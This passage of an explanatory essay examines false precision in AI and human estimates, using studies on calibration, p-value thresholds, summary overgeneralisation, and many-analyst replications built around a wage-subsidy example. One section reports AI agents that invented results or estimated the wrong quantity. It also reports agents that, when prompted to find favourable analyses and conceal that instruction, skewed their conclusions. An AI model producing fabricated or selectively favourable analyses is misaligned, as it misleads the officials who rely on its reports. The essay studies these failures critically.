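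*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that invented facts, stereotyped stories and needlessly long reasoning about 2 + 3 are all forms of miscalibration. This view may help developers, who could then train models toward a single goal. It helps reviewers less, because looking up a source, correcting a biased comparison and widening a range are different tasks.

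### Decimals, round numbers and words

The AI agent calculated its original answer of 7,640 jobs as 38.2% of 20,000 hires. If the evidence shows only that the share is between 30% and 46%, the number of jobs could be anywhere from 6,000 to 9,200. The evidence would then not support the last three digits of 7,640, even if a perfect count later found exactly that number.

Rounding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Most readers would take "about 8,000 jobs" to mean roughly 7,500 to 8,500, which is still much narrower than the evidence supports. Long numbers aren't always falsely precise, either. If the ministry's payment records list 19,874 subsidised hires, that figure doesn't need rounding, and analysts are right to keep extra decimals during a calculation.

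A conclusion can also have false precision without containing a number. Suppose a study finds that subsidised firms in three regions employed 2.4% more people after a year than similar unsubsidised firms. The summary "wage subsidies raise employment" omits the regions, the year and the comparison. It is a broader claim than the original finding, despite being vaguer, because it covers schemes, countries and decades that the study did not examine.

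### Why people supply and prefer exact figures

Economists gave exact answers on weak evidence long before they had AI. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) describes this as certainty that is not credible. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed American laws would affect the federal budget. In 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the estimate was uncertain, but gave no range. Manski quotes an economist who thought that analysts predicting tax revenue could often honestly report half or twice their figure. If the same were true of this bill, estimates of about $170 billion or $670 billion would have been equally defensible.

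Manski describes several incentives to overstate certainty. Statistical agencies may fear losing funding if they admit doubts, and researchers get more credit for strong findings. When Manski presented early work on reporting ranges, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "The client needs a point," meaning a single estimate.

Researchers can also get an exact answer by changing the question. Manski gives the example of an analysis that combined 134 studies of weight-loss surgery from around the world. It found that patients lost 61.2% of their excess weight on average, with a 95% range of 58.1% to 64.4%. The studies covered different patients, followed them for different periods and measured weight loss in different ways, so it isn't clear what a doctor should conclude about the next patient.

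An AI agent that summarises past research could produce a misleading range for the wage subsidy in the same way. Suppose it finds 56 earlier schemes that raised employment by 2.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points. Even if every study measured its scheme perfectly, the 95% range would be 2.2% to 2.6% for the average scheme and 0.9% to 3.9% for the next scheme. Both ranges are correct, but the official needs the one for the next scheme.

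People who receive estimates often prefer precise ones too. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe an experiment from their earlier paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They showed people two estimates of the number of UN member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the correct answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second included that number.

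Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. They measure error relative to the width of the range, as

*(true value − midpoint) / width.*

When the true value is 14 away from the midpoint of the range 140–150, the error is 1.4 times the range's width. For the range 144–146, the same error is seven times the width, so people should judge that estimate more harshly. The paper also notes that listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but often learn only later whether it was accurate. This gives forecasters a reason to be too exact. Training AI models on people's immediate ratings of answers may give the models a similar incentive.

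The preference for 140–150 is reasonable, since that range gives a much better idea of the size of the United Nations. But the participants' choice had no consequences. A narrow range that just misses the truth does more harm when a decision depends on a threshold that lies between the range and the true value.

### What a narrow range does to a decision

If each percentage point of extra employment is worth €60 million to the public, the €120 million wage subsidy must raise employment by more than 2% to be worthwhile. If errors follow the normal curve, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the range of 0.9% to 3.9% has a standard error of 1.5/1.96, or 0.77 points. The estimate of 2.4% is therefore 0.4 points, or 0.52 standard errors, above the threshold, which leaves a 30% chance that the subsidy costs more than it is worth.

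With the model's range of 2.2% to 2.6%, the standard error would be only 0.10 percentage points, and the threshold would be almost four standard errors away.

| | Supported range, 0.9% to 3.9% | Stated range, 2.2% to 2.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling short of 2% | 30% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Expected net benefit of approving | €24 million | €24 million |
| Most that it could be worth paying to learn the true effect first | €8.8 million | About €60 |

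An official who must decide on the scheme today and cares only about the average result should approve it in both cases. False precision does harm by making further work look pointless. Under the supported range, the scheme has a 30% chance of falling short, and loses about €29 million on average when it does. Avoiding those losses is worth up to €8.8 million, enough to pay for a good pilot study, but an official who believes the stated range would not spend €100 on one.

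Manski argues more generally that someone who treats one estimate as the truth has no reason to learn more or to spread the risk. An official who wanted to limit the largest possible regret, for example, might subsidise only some regions at first. If the effect could be anything from 0.9% to 3.9%, full coverage could be €66 million worse than doing nothing, or €114 million better. Covering 63% of the country limits the largest possible regret to €42 million. But if the official believes the narrower range of 2.2% to 2.6%, every value in it favours full coverage.

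### Ranges that are too narrow

Researchers test whether AI models give ranges that are too narrow by asking for many ranges and counting how many contain the right answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) did this with FermiEval, a test made up of questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Answers are scored in powers of ten. On 500 test questions, small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were asked for ranges that had a 99% chance of containing the answer, but their ranges contained it only 65% of the time on average.

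Asking GPT-4o mini for more certainty hardly changed how often its ranges contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. People behave similarly. In Yaniv and Foster's experiments, 95% ranges contained the truth 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than the ranges people gave when asked only for ranges they felt comfortable with.

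Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a "perception tunnel". The model has evidence for a full spread of possible answers but uses only a slice of it each time, as if that slice were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range drawn from it covers 64% of the full spread (0.99 × 65%), and a 90% range covers 59%. This would explain why coverage barely changes with the confidence level, but the researchers present it as an assumption and did not observe such a slice inside a model.

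If the theory is right, asking repeatedly should help, because each answer comes from a different slice of the full spread. The researchers prove that an analyst could then recover the correct 95% range by collecting many 95% ranges and taking the lower limit that only 2.5% of the lower limits fall below and the upper limit that only 2.5% of the upper limits exceed. This would not help if the full spread were wrong.

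Their main correction, conformal prediction, does not depend on the theory. It uses past cases with known answers to find out how much wider the ranges should be:

1. For each past case, measure how far the true answer fell outside the model's range (a negative number if it fell inside).
2. Put these misses in order, from smallest to largest.
3. For a 95% range and *n* past cases, take the miss in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
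4. Extend both ends of every new range by that amount.

With 19 past estimates of employment schemes, step 3 selects the 19th miss, which is the largest. If that miss was 1.3 percentage points, the model's range of 2.2% to 2.6% widens to 0.9% to 3.9%. With this method, the ranges from all the models that Epstein and colleagues tested contained the true value close to as often as they were supposed to. A score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width also improved, by about a quarter for 90% ranges and by more than half for 99% ranges.

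The method guarantees coverage only if the new case resembles the past ones, and many policy questions have few past cases. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT what limit the American government should set for ozone in the air. ChatGPT's answer was to lower the limit from 70 parts per billion to exactly 60. Nobody can measure how often such recommendations are right, because the government sets basically one national limit per pollutant. He argues that a court would reject a rule based only on this answer, and that officials would still have to compare the consequences of different limits.

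### Whether newer models do better

The models in FermiEval were small even by 2025 standards. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger and mostly newer models on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older news articles before giving a 90% range. The best model's ranges (Gemini 3.1 Pro) contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's (DeepSeek v3.2) did so 61.5% of the time.

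Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but some of the gains were small. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the correct answer 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5.1, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 questions. GPT-5.1 also scored better when the width of the ranges was taken into account. All the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the question was. The models did worst on large quantities. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000.

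GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% when the researchers didn't specify a confidence level. An official who asks only for "a plausible range" will therefore probably get one that is too narrow, even compared with the ranges the model gives when asked for a specific confidence level.

In other 2026 tests, models stated how confident they were in a single answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence Anthropic's Fable 5 stated was close to its actual accuracy when the evidence was easy to find and slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

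| Who gave the answers | Type of question | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Yaniv and Foster) | General knowledge | 95% | 43% |
| Small models (Epstein and colleagues) | Rough estimates | 99% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Qin and Andriushchenko) | Forecasts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) | Questions with evidence to find | 98% | 82% |

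The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend, or to show that models are better calibrated than people. But every group in the table was right less often than it expected.

Estimating cause and effect from data is a task closer to the wage subsidy. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated artificial data from causal relationships they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. In one case, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while an unrecorded soil property affects both irrigation and erosion. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and the model has to recognise this and decline to answer.

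GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong result, which include the ones it should decline, compared with 81% for the older GPT-5.5. This is a large improvement in declining to give a number when it should, and failing to do so is the most extreme case of false precision. On numerical tasks, an error score that also penalises bad ranges fell from 1.31 for GPT-5.5 to 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra. However, each run had only about 34 right-or-wrong tasks and 39 numerical ones, and GPT-6 Astra's overall score varied by almost a factor of two between runs.

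The way a user asks about confidence can also change how much confidence a model expresses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model questions on which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it used a numerical scale. Asking for a number may therefore make false precision worse, although this result comes from a single model.

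Models are also more confident in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how likely each of four options was to be correct. Only one could be right, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model had, depending on how confidence was measured. An official who wants a second opinion on 2.4% might get a less overconfident one by presenting the figure as their own, but the model's stated confidence would probably still be too high.

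### Significance and missing qualifications

An analysis can report its uncertainty range correctly and still draw too firm a conclusion from it. Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether AI models treat 0.05 as a line between an effect and no effect.

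In one question, the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average and patients in another lived 7.5, then asked which statement summarised the results most accurately. The correct answer was that the first group had lived longer on average, whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. The model chose that answer in all 100 trials when the p-value was 0.049 and in none when it was 0.051. It made no such mistakes when each option began by stating that it concerned only the people in the study.

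Another question was whether a patient would be more likely to recover with drug A, which had cured 52% of patients in a trial, or drug B, which had cured 44%. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, so it is 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. OpenAI's o3-mini favoured drug A in all 100 runs when the p-value was 0.049 and in none when it was 0.051.

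Warning the models did little good. McShane and colleagues gave them the American Statistical Association's advice not to base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Claude 3 Haiku had answered the drug question correctly every time without the advice, but with it, the model was wrong in 83 of 100 trials when the p-value was 0.051. The researchers suspect that mentioning p-values makes models give them more weight.

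The same habit would produce a misleading "yes" answer for the wage subsidy. An estimate of 2.4% with a range of 0.9% to 3.9% has a p-value of about 0.002 against no effect. It is therefore true that "the subsidy has a significant effect on employment", but there is still a 30% chance that the effect is too small to justify the budget.

Summaries can lose qualifications too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Peters and Chin-Yee, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries turned a finding about particular people into a general claim, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. "Subsidised firms in three regions employed more people" might become "wage subsidies raise employment" or "governments should subsidise hiring".

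Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries contained one, rising to 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number was 31 without that instruction and 24 with it. In a separate comparison on full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

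Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced, so the rates may be out of date. Still, the finding that asking a model to be accurate can backfire is a good reason to compare a summary with its source rather than rely on the prompt.

### How people read the answers

Users might correct for all this if they could tell which answers were doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can do so, using 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability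 it assigned to its answer, which chat users don't normally see.

The researchers compared how well the models' internal confidence and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75–78%, but people who read the normal explanations scored only 59–60%. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that did not reach readers.

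In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A forty-page report on the wage subsidy could likewise gain an official's trust without containing more evidence than a one-page note.

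The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lower when the model's answer included "not sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two happened to match. For those responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers.

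However, the participants' own answers did not improve. Most lacked the expertise to find a better answer, even when they knew that the model's was doubtful. The warning could be more useful at work than in the experiment, because an official has more options, such as delaying the decision or asking a specialist. But the warning has to reflect how reliable the model actually is. If GPT-5.6 Sol reports 98% confidence on nearly every answer, expressing that confidence in words won't help anyone find the 18% that are wrong.

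### Whether decision-makers need one number

Manski retells a story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Many advisers believe that officials will misread or ignore a range. If they are right, honestly reporting one would do no good.

*Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* suggests that most policy makers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, and most of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred a narrow wrong range to a wide correct one. People who quote an analysis can also leave out the uncertainty that the analysts reported. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a study of the British debate on minimum alcohol prices, an academic complained that supporters quoted the number of lives saved with too much certainty,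 but did not expect a minister to announce "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35".

But people who prefer a single number may still be able to use a range. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment took uncertainty into account, lowering their confidence when the wording was less certain. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach, reports that many officials do want to know about uncertainty. It finds mixed evidence on public confidence, which can fall or rise when scientists admit doubts. Manski finds little support in psychology for the idea that people can't cope with uncertainty. He argues partly that extreme intolerance of uncertainty is rare, but this argument is weak because people can dislike ranges without having a clinical disorder.

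These experiments show that people can respond to uncertainty to some extent, but none compared the decisions of officials given a range with those of officials given a single number. They therefore don't show how much better a minister would decide with a range.

The official can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a better single number, such as "There is a 30% chance that the subsidy won't be worth its cost." This figure captures the part of the range that matters for the decision. The European food authority's guidance also covers decision-makers who insist on a yes or no. If they first say how much certainty they require, the scientists can give an unqualified answer. For example, a minister who will accept at most a 20% chance of failure can be told that the evidence for the subsidy is not yet good enough.

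An official can sometimes choose using only the best estimate, and Manski shows how to check this when considering every possibility would take too much effort. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and, if the estimate is right, the best option scores 0.9 and the second option 0.6. If the official is 95% sure of the estimate, the best option is worth at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, even if it scores 0 whenever the estimate is wrong. The second option is worth at most 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05, or 0.62, even if it scores 1 whenever the estimate is wrong, so no further analysis could change the choice. If the official is only 70% sure, the figures are 0.63 and 0.72, and the second option might be better. False precision is especially harmful here, because an official who is wrongly 95% sure will skip an analysis that could have changed the decision.

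Budgets and accounts need single figures, because a government can't pay an employer "between €400 and €600". Manski accepts this, and suggests that the Congressional Budget Office keep its single figure for the accounts and publish low and high estimates beside it. The ministry could likewise enter €120 million in its budget and tell the minister there is a 30% chance that part of it will be wasted.

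## How one AI estimate hides other defensible results

The 30% figure comes from a range of 0.9% to 3.9% for the subsidy's effect on employment. Suppose an agent got that range by comparing subsidised firms with similar firms in the same regions. A second agent with the same records might instead compare them with similar firms in neighbouring regions and estimate an effect of 1.1%. Both comparisons could be defensible, but a minister who receives only the first report won't see the second estimate.

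A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the analyst repeated the same method on new samples. For the subsidy, the standard error of 0.77 percentage points reflects chance differences in which firms were in the data. It is calculated with the comparison group, the definition of employment and every other choice held fixed. Even a correctly calculated standard error therefore leaves out the effect of choosing another method, which is a separate problem from the overconfident ranges described earlier.

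A nonstandard error is the spread in results that arises when competent analysts make different defensible choices with the same data. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measures this spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. This measure ignores extreme results, such as one team's estimate of a +74,491% change a year. The nonstandard error would be zero if all analysts used the same method, even a bad one.

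### When many teams analyse the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of background variables, such as a player's position or height.

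The split between 20 and nine makes the teams look further apart than they were, since 16 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.4. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but one had a 95% range of 1.04 to 1.57, which is significant, and the other had 0.77 to 2.13, which is not. Other teams differed more, with one reporting 1.03 (range 1.01 to 1.05) and another 1.71 (range 1.70 to 1.72). Someone who read only one of these two reports would think the answer was known almost exactly. The team that reported 1.71 did not account for the same players and referees appearing many times, which probably made its range too narrow, so part of this gap probably reflects a weaker analysis.

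Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in a European share index future. One hypothesis was that market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, had not changed. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the spread of estimates across teams, called the nonstandard error, was 6.7 percentage points. The median team's standard error implied a spread of only about 3.4 points. The teams disagreed partly because they compared price changes over different time periods. Those that used seconds and minutes tended to find a decline in efficiency, while some that used days and months found an increase.

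The teams had little reason to look for a striking result, because the organisers had promised coauthorship to everyone who finished. They mostly underestimated how much they would disagree. Some of the disagreement reflected quality, since results varied less among papers that reviewers rated more highly.

### Combining the two errors

In an invented example, many economists analyse the wage-subsidy records independently, and their choices of method give their estimates a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. If *a* is the standard error and *b* is the standard deviation due to analysts' choices, the total error is

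*√(a² + b²) = √(0.77² + 1.0²) = 1.26 percentage points.*

If both errors are normally distributed, the 95% range widens from 0.9–3.9% to between −0.1% and 4.9%. The chance that the effect falls short of the 2% needed to justify the subsidy rises from 30% to 38%. Even a sample a hundred times as large, which would cut the standard error to 0.08 points, would leave the total error at 1.00 points.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, meaning that an analyst's choice of method doesn't depend on how the sample happened to turn out. An agent that tries several methods and reports the largest effect violates this assumption. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the total is √(a² + b² + 2ρab), which is 1.54 points when ρ is 0.5. The formula also leaves out any mistake that all the economists share, because a shared mistake doesn't make their estimates differ.

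### Thousands of AI analyses

Menkveld and colleagues estimate that their project took about 27 person-years of work, so people will only ever study a few questions this way. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the soccer records, using AI agents built on four models. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own method. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

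The 3,303 runs that passed still produced different results. In a dataset of American election surveys, agents tested the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their ideology more closely. The valid estimates ranged from negative to positive, even though the agents had been given the exact quantity to estimate. The agents differed in how many background variables they included, which type of regression they used and how they combined election years.

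Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt's attitude to the hypothesis. One version said it was probably false, one was neutral and one expressed confidence in it. Two others told the agent to search for the most favourable analysis, and the stronger of these added that the user didn't care how the agent reached the result and that the report should not mention the instruction. In the election data, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the strongest prompt than with the sceptical one. In data from an experiment on AI-assisted programming, it was 66 points higher.

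Most of the shift came from the demands for support. Describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

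Calling the wage subsidy "promising" therefore probably doesn't bias the agent much, but asking for the strongest case in its favour may well do so. A commissioner who asks for that case could then give the minister a report with real data, working code and a standard method. A reviewer who checked every line might find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in which of several acceptable analyses the agent reported.

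A commissioner can also get the desired answer from a neutral prompt by running it repeatedly and keeping only a favorable report. If one in five valid analyses supports the subsidy, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one that does (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts along with the data and code. This would expose a biased instruction but not the discarded reports, so the commissioner would also have to disclose every run.

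### Whether trading volume rose or fell

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of the 164-team study with 150 agents built on two Claude models. The agents tested six hypotheses about trading from 2015 to 2024 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The whole experiment cost $1,558. The table gives the results for four of the hypotheses, with estimates in per cent a year and spreads in percentage points.

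| What the agents estimated | Median estimate | Interquartile range | Range within each option of the main choice | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or number of shares |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithms or original units |
| Realised spread (what dealers keep of that gap) | 4.75 | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades |
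| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | How to measure it |

The agents' volume results differed widely, almost entirely because some measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Those using dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those using shares found a fall of about 4.6%. The interquartile range was 10.69 across all agents, roughly the distance between the two groups, but 0.25 or less within each group. Both results can be true, because when share prices rise, the dollar value traded can grow even as fewer shares change hands.

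A reader of only one report would see a rise or a fall, with a small standard error. All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant. Agents were told to explain their measure briefly, so a careful reader could learn that an agent had used dollars. But the standard error shows only how precisely the agent estimated the trend in dollars, so the reader couldn't tell from it that counting shares would reverse the answer.

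A single wide range covering both groups, as in the wage-subsidy example, would not help here, because the groups measured different things and most estimates lie near one end or the other. A broker who charges a percentage of the value needs the first figure, and one who charges a fee per share needs the second. The user can solve this by saying which figure they want, if someone tells them there is a choice.

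The results for market efficiency and the realised spread are harder to deal with. When the agents were grouped by their main choice, estimates still varied by more than a percentage point within every group, so a user would have to settle several technical questions to get a stable answer.

### Why review did not produce agreement

After the first round, two AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. In these revisions, 42% of agents changed at least one measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. On volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median and 40% moved away from it.

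This makes sense if several choices are defensible. A reviewer can reasonably criticize dollar volume for rising with prices, or share volume for ignoring how much money is at stake. Each criticism pushes an agent towards the measure that another agent has just abandoned. Review can correct mistakes, but in this case there was often no single correct measure.

Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80–99%. But on volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most switches should have gone in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly copying.

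The evidence of copying is weaker for market efficiency, where 71% of the agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, the measure used in the top reports. They might have switched because they recognised a better method. But copying would have produced the same agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the variance ratio is better.

The human teams in the earlier study did converge, and their nonstandard errors fell by 47.2% over the whole feedback process. But the teams also read the five best papers and had a final chance to adopt other teams' results, so the drop does not show that written criticism from people works better than criticism from AI.

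### Agreement between copies of a model

An official might try to avoid this by asking the same model to do the analysis 50 times. They might reason that if all 50 runs agree, the result must be robust, because an arbitrary choice would have varied between runs.

Agreement between runs makes it unlikely that a result came from a random slip, such as a mistyped variable name in one run. But copies of a model can make the same arbitrary choice every time. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 50 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency by the variance ratio, while 87% of those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation. An official who had used only Opus would not have learned that autocorrelation was another option.

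Using a different company's model can give an equally misleading consensus. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.69 to 1.69. The one agent that measured it in dollars found a 5.8% rise, close to the Claude agents' results with that measure. The OpenAI agents agreed more because they tended to choose the same measure, though the question was just as ambiguous.

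A mixture of models is better, but their errors still overlap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of *n* equally accurate estimates all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

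*n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.44, nine estimates are worth two independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 2.3.

Some methods may not appear in any model's analysis. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, while 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Disagreement between runs is useful evidence that a choice matters, but agreement is much weaker evidence that no choice does.

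### Running every defensible analysis

A more promising idea is to have AI list the defensible choices, run every combination and report how often the conclusion holds. Researchers devised this method, called multiverse analysis, before AI agents existed, but it took too much work for most of them to use.

Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for a published paper, with different agents for different steps:

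1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate from its data.
2. Another lists the choices that a researcher could have made, such as which firms to include or which control variables to use.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and fixes the test of statistical significance before anyone has seen an alternative result.
4. A fourth writes code that runs the selected combinations.
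5. A fifth checks the code, and the results count only once all serious errors are resolved.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal. It ran 1,755 specifications, meaning complete combinations of choices, at a median cost of $56 a paper. The direction of the published result usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. In the anonymized Paper C, 95% of specifications had the published sign, but only 3% were also significant. Five of the ten papers included a specific claim about robustness that their own data did not support.

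The method can also strengthen a result. All 216 specifications for Paper A gave a positive effect, which is much better evidence of the effect's direction than the few extra checks papers usually report. The same analysis suggested that the effect was about half as large as Paper A estimated.

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), Gao and Xiao extended the approach to 324 papers and 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% of the specifications for a claim had the published sign, and 25% were also significant at a looser threshold. For 16% of the claims, changing one choice cut the share of specifications that supported the claim from at least 50% to 10% or less. But the agents usually had to rebuild the data, and they reproduced only 42% of the original estimates, so some of the apparent fragility may come from differences in the data.

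The share of specifications in which a result is significant doesn't show whether the finding is true. A real effect can lose significance in specifications that use a small sample or a noisy measure, so Gao and Xiao do not expect a credible study to pass in every specification. Paper J's result, by contrast, was significant in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it.

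### Who decides what is defensible

The share of specifications that support a conclusion depends on which ones the analyst includes. In an invented example, an agent runs 96 specifications to estimate the effect of the wage subsidy, which coincided with an economic recovery. Half compare firms' hiring with their own hiring a year earlier, and all 48 of these support the subsidy. The other half compare the firms with similar firms outside the scheme, and 12 of these support it, for a total of 60 out of 96, or 63%. But the first comparison counts hiring caused by the recovery as an effect of the subsidy, and excluding those specifications lowers the share to 12 out of 48, or 25%.

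In Gao and Xiao's system, people choose the papers and confirm each one's main claim, but an AI agent makes this decision by rating the options. An option must estimate the same quantity as the paper, suit the study's design and not duplicate another option. In three of the ten papers, the agent rated a choice behind the paper's main result as invalid.

Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with the Claude agents on 66% of the options that could be matched between the two. The two assessments reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers and differed on the other four. This table shows, for five of the papers, the share of specifications that kept both the published sign and its significance.

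| Paper | Claude agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Test of significance |
| C | 3% | 6% | Same verdict |
| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | Test of significance |
| H | 0% | 38% | Test of significance |
| I | 10% | 46% | GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control for earlier trends |

For papers A, D and H, the models largely agreed on the direction of the effect but disagreed about how to test it. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's test for Paper H but approved no significance test for papers A and D. So an analysis meant to remove the dependence on one analyst's choices still depends on another analyst's choice of what to allow. Paper I shows a further weakness, since the count omits any method that nobody proposes.

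AI therefore makes the problem much easier to see, but doesn't cure it. A minister who learns that the estimate is 2.4% with one comparison group and 1.1% with another can ask an economist which group is more suitable. The minister could not have asked that after reading only the first report. Gao and Xiao likewise present their results as evidence for people to argue about and warn against treating them as automated verdicts.

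Deciding which options to allow also takes a lot of people's time, even though the analysis is cheap. The agents listed between 138 and 266 options for each paper. At two minutes an option, an economist would need almost seven hours to rule on 200 of them. At €60 an hour, that would cost €400, several times the price of the AI's work. The economist could save time by ruling only on the few choices likely to matter most, but should do so before the agent runs anything. Otherwise, someone who already knows that one comparison gives 2.4% and the other 1.1% will more easily see faults in the result they like less.

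## Whether machines can do the checking

An economist's time to decide which analyses to allow can cost several times as much as having AI agents run them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this imbalance will grow across the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.)

### The race between doing and checking

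Their argument has five steps:

1. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, so it pays to automate more tasks.
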